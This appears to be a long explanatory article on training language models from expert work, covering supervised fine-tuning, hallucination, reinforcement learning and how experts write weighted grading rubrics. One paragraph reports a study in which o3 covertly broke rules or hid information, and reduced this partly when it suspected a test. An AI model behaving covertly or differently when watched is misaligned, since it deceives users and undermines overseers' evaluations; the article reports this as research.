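Rubrics and preference data record what raters like, but learners' approval can be a poor guide to what they learn. In a 2019 study of physics classes at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students in active sessions learned more than students who heard a polished lecture, but felt they had learned less. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize it had hurt their exam results.

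Experts' opinions also depend on their role. In Google's 2025 arena, educators who acted as students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals. Educators who read the same conversations afterward preferred Gemini. One participant wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was bad tutoring. The reviewers' view is more consistent with the research on prompting, but nobody measured whether Gemini's users would have learned more. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well scores on their rubric translate into learning.

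The UK trial offers some evidence for relying on expert approval, since tutors accepted most of LearnLM's messages and its students did at least as well as those with human tutors. But students never saw the messages tutors rejected, so the trial couldn't compare the effects of approved and rejected messages.

*StudentBench* comes closer to a direct test because it has both expert ratings and learning gains for many of the same models. In 2,028 comparisons, expert tutors tended to prefer the lesson plans and practice problems from Anthropic's models. Students also tended to dispute fewer answers from models whose practice problems the experts preferred, so the experts were probably noticing real differences in quality. The learning gains don't clearly follow the same order. Among the strongest mathematics students, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini models, and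 a different model led in each of the exam's seven subject areas. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, given so many models and only an hour of tutoring. Still, the results give a developer little reason to assume that students learn most from the answers experts like best.

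## What imitation of expert answers changes in a model

A model trained on a doctor's answer by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns the wording as well as the method, because the loss counts every token. A student can learn the method from the same answer and forget how the doctor worded it.

### Why style comes with the substance

Suppose the doctor's answer to the nurse has 120 tokens, and one of them is the "9" in "about 9%". Raising the probability of that token from 0.10 to 0.80 lowers the sum of the negative log probabilities by 2.1. Raising the probability of each of 20 tokens of ordinary phrasing from 0.30 to 0.60 lowers the sum by 13.9, so most of the improvement in this example comes from matching the doctor's phrasing.

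The model learns answer length in the same way. Each demonstration ends with a token that marks the end of the answer, and training makes that token likely after about as much text as the doctor wrote. If she puts her figures in a table, the model becomes more likely to use tables. If all her answers end with a sentence such as "This assumes that she has no family history", the model learns to end with a caveat even when none is needed, because the loss is the same whether she thought about the caveat or added it out of habit.

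Fine-tuning can change a model's tone quickly. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that prompting failed to make a small Llama model reply in a natural, conversational way. Fine-tuning soon succeeded, with no sign that the content of the replies got worse.

To avoid harmful changes, several of the methods that *PriFT* (2026) compares put more weight on tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. That wouldn't reliably favor substance over style. The "9" in the doctor's answer would count for less than her stock phrases, because the model gives it a probability of only 0.10.

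### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. It is the exponential of the mean loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

For two phrases of four tokens each:

- Token probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a perplexity of 2.
- Token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 give a perplexity of 4.

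A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely ones. SFT lowers the perplexity of the demonstrations, but perplexity on other good answers is a poor guide to how well the model writes. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the perplexity of unseen forum answers rose during training, which is normally a bad sign, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's own answers rose too. The researchers therefore chose the best version of the model by hand.

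### Whether fine-tuning only selects a style

LIMA was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Most of the answers came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 in a uniform tone. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

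Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to people. On this view, the base model could already work out the patient's 9%, and demonstrations only teach it to present the result as an answer.

Preference ratings are weak evidence of what a model learns from imitation, because a fluent style can hide mistakes. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained to imitate stronger ones improved in style and in following instructions, but fell short in factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

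In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on varying numbers of solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. The model scored 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples, compared with 14.7% after training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. However, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the model trained on LIMA 84.4% of the time when it compared the two. Two of the three researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more examples help.

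The gain from mathematics examples doesn't prove that the model learned new mathematics, since the examples may have brought out an ability it already had. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to measure this by asking how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

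$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P): \text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain compressed examples for prompting or training the model, or a small set of extra parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

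Without such help, the three pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program the size of an image file raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Very little information was enough to bring out most of the ability, which supports the hypothesis. But a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score, so the last few points can require much more information.

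Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial only if a model can gain it by retraining its final output layer, and retraining that layer alone isn't enough for good results on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to draw the line there. Both sides accept the practical finding for developers, which is that a few examples set the style but the highest scores on hard tasks require many more.

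### Learning from model-written answers

If fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities a model already has, it may matter whether the demonstrations resemble what the model would write. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned two small models on human-written answers from public datasets and, separately, on answers to the same questions by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

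| Task | Mistral-7B, human answers | Mistral-7B, GPT-4 answers | Llama2-13B, human answers | Llama2-13B, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

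Training on GPT-4's answers produced higher scores in every comparison, though some of the margins for Llama are too small to mean much. Training on Claude's answers gave similar results. Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any of this training, so training on 1,000 human solutions barely changed its score.

The greater length of model-written explanations does not seem to account for the difference. GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, but when Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on even longer, step-by-step solutions from GPT-4, Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

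The researchers argue that familiarity also matters, and measure it by perplexity, which is higher when a model has more difficulty predicting a text. For both small models, the human answers had much higher perplexity than GPT-4's or Claude's. To separate wording from content, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then trained Mistral on versions with lower or higher perplexity. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on versions with a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on those at 4.7. On common-sense questions the gap was only 2 points. Paraphrasing might also have made some solutions less clear, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of familiarity.

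Two further experiments kept more of Mistral's own wording. In the first, Mistral rewrote the human GSM8K solutions in its own style. Training on the rewrites that still reached the right answer raised its score from 43.4% to 51.0%. In the second, Mistral answered each question and GPT-4 corrected only the mistakes. Training on the corrected answers gave 56.2% on GSM8K, slightly less than training on GPT-4's own answers, and 31.4% on algebra, slightly more.

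However, perplexity can be a misleading way to choose data. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step or repetitive text often has low perplexity even when the model would rarely write that way. To address this, they have the model answer another question, put that answer in the prompt as an example of the model's style, and then calculate the perplexity of the candidate answer. They call this measure self-aligned perplexity.

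For Mistral on GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had lower ordinary perplexity than step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09), but the step-by-step answers led to a higher score (62.7% against 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity ranked the two correctly. Choosing the source of answers by self-aligned perplexity gave an average score of 64.19% across all tasks and models, compared with 62.97% for the average source and about 63.5% for the best single source. The improvement is small, but the method needs only 50 sample answers per source.

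The choice of source can matter much more for reasoning traces. The Korean company Motif Technologies describes an extreme case in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025). Its model scored 51.8% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Adding traces from the model seed-oss-36b raised this to 63.7%, while adding traces from the larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%, which shows that a stronger teacher isn't always a better one. Motif hypothesizes that the larger model's reasoning was too different in structure from its own model's.

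### What this means for paying experts

These findings weaken the case for paying experts to write whole answers to questions that models can already answer. A developer may get more from the same experts by paying them for other work.

One option is to pay experts to write prompts and have a model draft the replies. A doctor, for example, knows what nurses ask. Zhou and colleagues compared a smaller model trained on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions with one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. Both datasets had good answers, but the varied questions gave clearly better results. Using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data brought no further gain.

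The doctor can also correct those drafts. If a draft answer to the nurse gives the chance as 9% "because the test has a 9% false-positive rate", she can replace that clause and leave the rest. If Ren and colleagues are right about familiarity, the model then learns more easily from the correction because the rest is in its own wording. In their experiment, GPT-4 made the corrections and often missed errors, which is a reason to hire an expert.

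A third possibility is to filter a model's own answers with grading criteria. On the common-sense questions, Mistral's own answers worked worse as training data than human ones (58.6% against 68.0%), even though the researchers had kept only answers with the right final choice. Many of the answers they kept had reached that choice through bad reasoning, and a criterion that covers the reasoning could have removed them.

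Whole answers are still worth buying when no model can produce a correct one, as with the competition problems that Mendes and colleagues used. They may also be worth buying when the model needs to learn the wording itself. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred human writing to a model's 82.7% of the time when the model had only instructions and examples in its prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on high-quality books, the judges preferred its writing.

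The evidence against human-written answers is also narrow. Ren and colleagues tested small models on questions with checkable answers, and the human solutions came from existing datasets, not from professionals paid to write demonstrations. None of these studies measured whether a model learns more from a doctor's reply to a worried patient than from GPT-4's reply.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

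An expert's answer may contain a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. Suppose a doctor writes that a test detects 83% of cases, a figure she knows from a leaflet. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to produce "83" even though the model has no basis for that number. Researchers have long suspected that this teaches models to make up plausible details.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with short factual questions, such as where a place is located. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

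The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping early therefore did little harm, because it had not yet memorized most of them. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, however, the model answered just 55.8% of test questions about facts it had originally known well. Training for equally long on well-known facts left it at 98.4%. Across the mixtures, overall test accuracy followed a simple formula:

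$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the training set. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning all the known facts raises accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points, and then learning all the unknown ones lowers it by about 4.2. Removing the unknown facts from the training set prevented this drop and did not itself lower accuracy.

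One of these researchers, Zorik Gekhman, later looked for the cause with a different team. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the model copies a habit of always answering, it runs out of room for facts, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a small Qwen model about invented places in real countries, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. If the habit of always answering were the main cause, the two kinds should do similar harm.

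Training on a million facts about invented places with realistic names cut the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while using codes instead of names cut it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. This is good evidence for interference, in which learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece also pushes the model toward answering "Greece" for Milan, because it represents the two names in similar ways.

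The researchers prevented most of the damage by saving a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then adding a penalty for moving away from that copy's output probabilities. In an experiment with real facts, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points from its peak. With the penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also protected known facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

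Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model had once answered correctly. A model may still copy a habit of guessing when it never knew the answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the kind of answer that such questions received in training. If those demonstrations confidently gave figures, the model does too. The doctor could avoid both problems by putting the leaflet in the prompt, so that the demonstration teaches the model to use a source.

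### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids unfamiliar text, because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Many researchers also think that what a model learns this way transfers better to new tasks. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, who trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed rules such as the values of the face cards. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they concluded that SFT tends to make models memorize their training data, while reinforcement learning helps them generalize. The 2026 paper itself found that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT in legal translation.

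*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin et al., 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same computer-generated mathematics problems. Models trained with SFT imitated the generator's worked solutions, while those trained with reinforcement learning received a reward for a correct final answer. The researchers then tested the models on similar problems and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different Wikipedia passages.

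| Model and training | Similar mathematics problems | HotpotQA (F1 score, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, no further training | 2.4% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SFT | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further training | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

SFT taught the smaller model more about the mathematics problems than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning helped both models more on HotpotQA. Kabra and colleagues conclude that only reinforcement learning taught a general skill of combining facts. That conclusion may be too strong for the larger model, because some of its HotpotQA gain may have come from formatting. Rewarding it only for putting its answer between the right tags raised its score from 0.59 to 0.64. The SFT solutions also came from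 a template, and an expert's explanation might transfer better.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises a broader objection. Chu and colleagues did not train on long reasoning traces, and another influential comparison trained for a relatively short time. Either choice could have put SFT at a disadvantage. Many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps old abilities, which differs from whether it applies new ones elsewhere.

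There is stronger evidence that ordinary SFT weakens a model's existing abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that it lowered scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Such losses can also make the new skill less useful. For example, a model that has learned to solve a mathematics problem may no longer follow a request to answer in lowercase letters.

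Forgetting also depends on whose text the model imitates. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training Mistral on human answers to common-sense questions lowered its GSM8K score from 41.3% to 25.8%, while training it on GPT-4's answers to the same questions raised the score to 46.2%. Unfamiliar text probably requires larger changes to the model, which can disturb other abilities.

This suggests a compromise in which the model writes its own text but still learns from the expert. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes one such method, self-distillation fine-tuning. A copy of the model receives the expert's demonstration and uses it to guide the original model as the original writes its own answer. This reduces forgetting and needs no reward. For the nurse's question, the copy would be given the doctor's reasoning for the 9% figure, while the original would have to work out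 the answer without that reasoning in its input.

Reinforcement learning can also harm a model. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed a model's behavior and reduced the set of problems the model could solve. A model that gets rewards for one successful approach may stop trying others.

### Training on the reasons for a behavior

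A demonstration shows what to do, but often not when to do it. Suppose the doctor recommends a second test in every answer. A model could learn to recommend one always, or only when a disease is so rare that most positive results are false. The demonstrations fit both rules equally well unless they state the reason. A model that learned the first rule would still recommend a second test in a group where half the people are ill, even though a positive result from the same test then means a 91% chance of illness.

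OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to teach reasons along with behavior. Melody Guan and colleagues described it in December 2024, mainly for deciding which requests a model should refuse. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant parts of OpenAI's written safety policy. It writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy, then an answer.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps only the good ones.
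3. SFT trains the model on the traces and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall the rules itself.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that checks answers against the policy.

People write the policy but not the traces or the answers. Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 models were better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around their safety rules, and that they refused fewer harmless requests. The method also worked on kinds of attack missing from the training data, which suggests that the models had learned more than a list of requests to refuse.

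In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research applied the method to covert behavior, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from users. They trained OpenAI's o3 to know and reason about a short set of principles against such behavior. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This compares the model before and after the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from stating the reasons. The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The rate could therefore be higher in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

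## How experts write a rubric

Teachers used rubrics long before AI companies did, largely because graders disagreed so much without them. In 1961, Paul Diederich and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American exam organization, asked 53 readers to grade 300 student essays on a nine-point scale without telling them what to look for. Every essay received at least five different grades, and about a third received all nine.

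A rubric sets out what markers should look for. In education, it usually lists what counts in an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor, according to *A review of rubric use in higher education*. Three to five levels are most common, according to a guide from HEQCO (2020), Ontario's council on the quality of higher education.

In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics. In the studies that reported how often two markers gave exactly the same score, the rate was mostly between 55% and 75%. Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics make marking more consistent, especially if they score several criteria separately, cover a single task, and come with marked examples or training for the markers. Susan Brookhart and Fei Chen updated the review in 2015 and were also broadly positive.

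*Scoring Rubric Development* (Moskal and Leydens, 2000) treats validity (whether a score measures what it should) separately from reliability, because markers who agree can still be wrong. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) notes that criticism of rubrics has grown along with the evidence for them.

The rubrics that AI companies buy take two of Jonsson and Svingby's recommendations further than most teachers' rubrics do. Each rubric usually covers a single prompt and may have dozens of criteria. Most use a yes or no for each criterion instead of levels of quality.

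### Deciding what a good answer must do

Suppose the doctor is writing a rubric for the question about the positive test, as the patient herself might ask it:

> I've tested positive in a routine screening and I'm scared. About 1% of people have this disease. The test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who don't. How likely is it that I have it?

The doctor begins by listing what a good answer must do. The patient asks only for a probability, but any good doctor would also tell her to have another test. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such points implicit requirements. Its example is an explanation of a medical treatment, which should mention side effects even if nobody asked about them. The expert blind spot makes implicit requirements easy to forget.

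A specific prompt makes the rubric easier to write. If the patient hadn't said how common the disease is, no single figure would be right, and the rubric would have to reward asking for the missing number. In *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) encouraged their writers to hint at the relevant country or state, partly because this makes the criteria less subjective.

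### Wording the criteria

The doctor's first draft might be a single sentence: "Gives the correct probability, explains it clearly, shows empathy and offers appropriate advice." If an answer does only three of the four, the grader can't say yes or no. The grader also has to know the correct probability and decide what counts as clear or appropriate. The doctor can fix these problems by following a few rules.

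| Rule | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for one thing | "States the chance of illness and advises a repeat test" | Two separate criteria |
| Avoid vague adjectives and adverbs | "Explains the result clearly" | "Says that some positive results come from ill people and others from healthy people" |
| Include the correct answer | "States the correct probability" | "States that the patient's chance of having the disease is about 9%" |
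| Make sense without the prompt or other criteria | "Says it is about 90%" | "Says that the patient's chance of having the disease is about 90%" |
| Accept equivalent answers | "Contains '9%'" | "States a chance of about 9% (for example, '1 in 11')" |

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes similar rules. One of its examples of a bad criterion is "Mentions the capital city of Canada", and the good version adds that the capital is Ottawa. Another criterion accepts any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, so it has to name all three winners. A grader can then check the answer without looking anything up.

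How much context a criterion needs depends on what the grader sees. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test from NVIDIA, shows the grader only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the original question. A reviewer sent back one writer's physics rubric because several criteria used variables defined only in earlier criteria.

A criterion that checks a number also needs a tolerance. One chemistry criterion in *ProfBench* accepts a pH of 9.05, give or take 0.05. The doctor could accept anything from 8% to 10%, so that an answer doesn't fail because of rounding.

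Some points don't have to be stated explicitly. "I can see why this is frightening" clearly acknowledges the patient's worry, but "Let's get you an answer quickly" only implies that the writer has noticed it. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, labels each criterion by whether the answer must state the point explicitly.

Short examples inside criteria also seem to help model graders agree with people. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without examples and found that the examples raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model instead reworded the criteria at greater length, agreement fell by about 0.2.

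Even careful writers break these rules. Akyürek and colleagues told their writers never to combine requirements in one criterion. Yet one of their published examples, about a bank that may run short of cash, has a 10-point criterion that requires an answer to state "all 4" of a list of steps. An answer that states only three gets no points for them. The writer may have thought that the steps only work together, but four separate criteria would have shown which step was missing.

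### Result, reasoning and presentation

A rubric can check an answer's conclusion or recommendation, its reasoning, and its presentation to the reader. If the doctor checked only the result, she would give full marks to an answer that copied the 9% from the test's false-positive rate. She would also give full marks to a kind and fluent answer that wrongly said 90% if she checked only the presentation.

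Wang and colleagues sort their criteria similarly. About 63% concern reasoning, 34% concern "extraction", or finding the right information, and 3% concern style. The boundaries are loose. In one chemistry task, the volume of a solution needed to reach a pH of 7 counts as extraction and the pH at a later point counts as reasoning, although a chemist would have to calculate both.

In some fields, a rubric can give credit for steps completed before there is any result. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the experiments in machine-learning papers. Its criteria check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to show success, but the first two kinds of criteria give partial credit to an agent that doesn't get that far.

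Partial credit is much of what a rubric adds to a simple answer check. *GIM* (2026), a set of 820 reasoning problems, uses exact answers for 292 of them. Its makers now say they would have written rubrics for all the problems, because marking answers only right or wrong discards partial credit.

### Penalties and weights

The doctor adds a penalty for the mistake she most expects, an answer of 90%. A penalty should describe something the answer does, such as "Says that the patient's chance of having the disease is about 90%", with a weight of −4. If she instead wrote "Doesn't say that the chance is about 90%", with a weight of +4, an empty answer would earn 4 points.

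The criterion also has to refer to the patient's chance of being ill. If it were just "Mentions 90%", a good answer would lose points for explaining that the test detects 90% of ill people.

Akyürek and colleagues also use penalties for irrelevant material. In one example, an answer loses points for discussing an unrelated section of US tax law. They tell writers not to repeat a criterion, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. The doctor's rubric takes 4 points from an answer of 90%, which already misses the points for 9%. This may look like repetition, but the penalty separates an answer that may badly frighten the patient from one that gives no figure and leaves her uninformed.

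Writers then give each criterion a weight. It's hard to say whether a criterion deserves a 6 or a 7, so Akyürek and colleagues had writers first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. Critically important criteria, for example, get 8 to 10 points. The researchers say choosing in two steps reduces noise and inconsistency.

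Sharma and colleagues use a scale from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 or 5 are for criteria that an answer must meet to be adequate, and −4 or −5 for errors that make it harmful or invalid. Smaller weights are for points that make an answer better or worse but don't decide whether it is acceptable. The doctor uses this scale for her finished rubric:

| Criterion | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that the patient's chance of having the disease is about 9% | Result | +5 |
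| Separates true positives (ill people the test detects) from false positives (healthy people it flags) | Reasoning | +2 |
| Advises a repeat test | Result | +2 |
| Explains what the test's accuracy figures mean: it detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 9% of healthy ones | Reasoning | +2 |
| Acknowledges the patient's worry | Presentation | +2 |
| Says that the patient's chance of having the disease is about 90% | Result | −4 |

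These weights are her own judgment. Another doctor might consider the repeat test essential and give it a 4, because 1 in 11 patients with this result is ill.

### Trying the rubric on answers

Before using the rubric, the doctor tries it on answers whose quality she already knows. She scores each answer with the formula from *TutorBench*, dividing the total weight of the criteria it meets by 13, the sum of the positive weights.

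- A full, kind and correct answer meets all five positive criteria and scores 13 out of 13.
- A blunt "About 9%" scores 5 out of 13, or 38%.
- A kind answer that gives the chance as 90% and advises a repeat test scores 2 + 2 − 4, or 0.

This is the order she wants. Without the penalty, the kind but wrong answer would have scored 31%, almost as much as the blunt but correct one.

An answer that meets every positive criterion except the first scores 8 out of 13, or 62%. That is higher than the score for an answer that gives only the figure, even though it never answers the patient's question. If the doctor thinks this ranking is wrong, she has to give the figure a weight of more than 8.

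The doctor should also test the rubric on an answer that gives the right figure for the wrong reason. Suppose a reply gives the answer as "about 9%, because the test has a 9% false-positive rate", acknowledges the patient's worry and advises a repeat test. It scores 9 out of 13, or 69%, because it misses the 4 points for reasoning but loses none for the false explanation. She could add a penalty for this explanation, but other wrong reasons would still go unpenalized, and each new criterion takes time to write and grade.

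A trial also shows which criteria are too easy. A criterion that every answer from a model meets doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the model should fail about half the items. Aiming for that rate could tempt writers to add obscure criteria that the model fails but no patient would care about, so a reviewer should ask what each difficult criterion is for. Wang and colleagues require their writers to justify every criterion in writing.

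*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests mixing the real criteria with impostors, such as generic remarks about quality or plausible items from a related subject. Five simulated experts rate how relevant each criterion is to the task. For the patient's question, an impostor might be "Is well organized" or "Describes the side effects of the treatment". If the doctor's criteria score no higher than the impostors, they are probably too general.

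### How researchers built five large sets

The best-documented expert rubrics belong to tests that researchers have published. OpenAI's HealthBench is the largest of the five sets compared here. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion sets out one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending a patient to urgent care when necessary, and adds or subtracts points. HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote roughly ten criteria for each conversation. They also agreed on 34 general criteria, each of which applies to a whole type of case.

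*PaperBench*, also from OpenAI, has 20 tasks but averages more than 400 criteria per task. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then checked it. The team had to contact 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks, from first reading to final approval. The engineers kept dividing requirements until they thought an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

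Starace and colleagues arranged their many criteria as a tree. The trunk is the whole paper, the branches are its main results, and the leaves are the individual yes-or-no criteria. Each branch or leaf has a weight relative to its immediate neighbors. If a branch has half the weight at its level, and a leaf has a fifth of the weight within that branch, the leaf counts for 1/2 × 1/5, or 10%, of the final score.

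A tree prevents a long list of minor checks from dominating the score. One *PaperBench* rubric has 1,963 leaves, and 1,815 of them only check whether the agent ran a particular piece of code. In a flat list with equal weights, those checks would make up 92% of the score. In a tree, their share depends on the weights of their branches, not on how many checks there are. The weights reflect how important a part is to the paper, not how hard it is to reproduce.

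For *ProfBench*, Wang and colleagues asked 38 people with experience in chemistry, physics, finance or consulting to set tasks that they might give a junior colleague, and barred them from using language models at any stage. One person wrote the prompt and the rubric and then used the rubric to mark three models' answers, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. Marking real answers tests the rubric, much as the doctor tested hers. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria, so even experienced professionals often need to revise what they write.

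*PRBench*, from Scale AI, covers law and finance. Of its 182 writers, those who wrote legal questions had a law degree, and those who wrote financial questions had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. Later, other experts judged every criterion and agreed with 93.9% of them, objecting to about one per rubric.

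Scale AI's *ResearchRubrics* tests AI agents that search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each prompt and rubric, a second worked with the first to revise them, and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, by which they mean people with a strong background in science or technology who are good at designing tasks. These experts worked on topics they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists. Familiarity with the topic is probably enough for a question about choosing an apartment, but relying on it would be risky for a question about a medical test.

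| Set | Writers | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | 10 | −10 to 10 |
| PaperBench | Two engineers and an author for each paper | 20 | 8,316 | 416 | Compared with neighbors in a tree |
| ProfBench | 38 professionals | 80 | 2,448 | 31 | Four levels of importance |
| PRBench | 182 professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 | −10 to 10, after choosing a level |
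| ResearchRubrics | Three people for each prompt | 101 | 2,593 | 26 | −5 to 5 |

The number of criteria a rubric needs depends on the task, so more aren't necessarily better. A program that reproduces a research paper may have hundreds of parts to check, while a reply to a patient may need only six criteria. The researchers' justifications for their weights differ mainly in how precisely they define the weights. A label such as "required for a minimally viable answer" is easier to apply than a number from 1 to 10, but both depend on someone's judgment. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

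### Newer sets from 2026

Several rubric sets from 2026 are as large as these, and some use models for part of the work. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, 71 experts in eight fields worked on 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria. A separate review checked each rubric for errors, repetition, gaps and valid solutions it would wrongly reject. The final test has 406 tasks, and only a model reviewed 12 of them.

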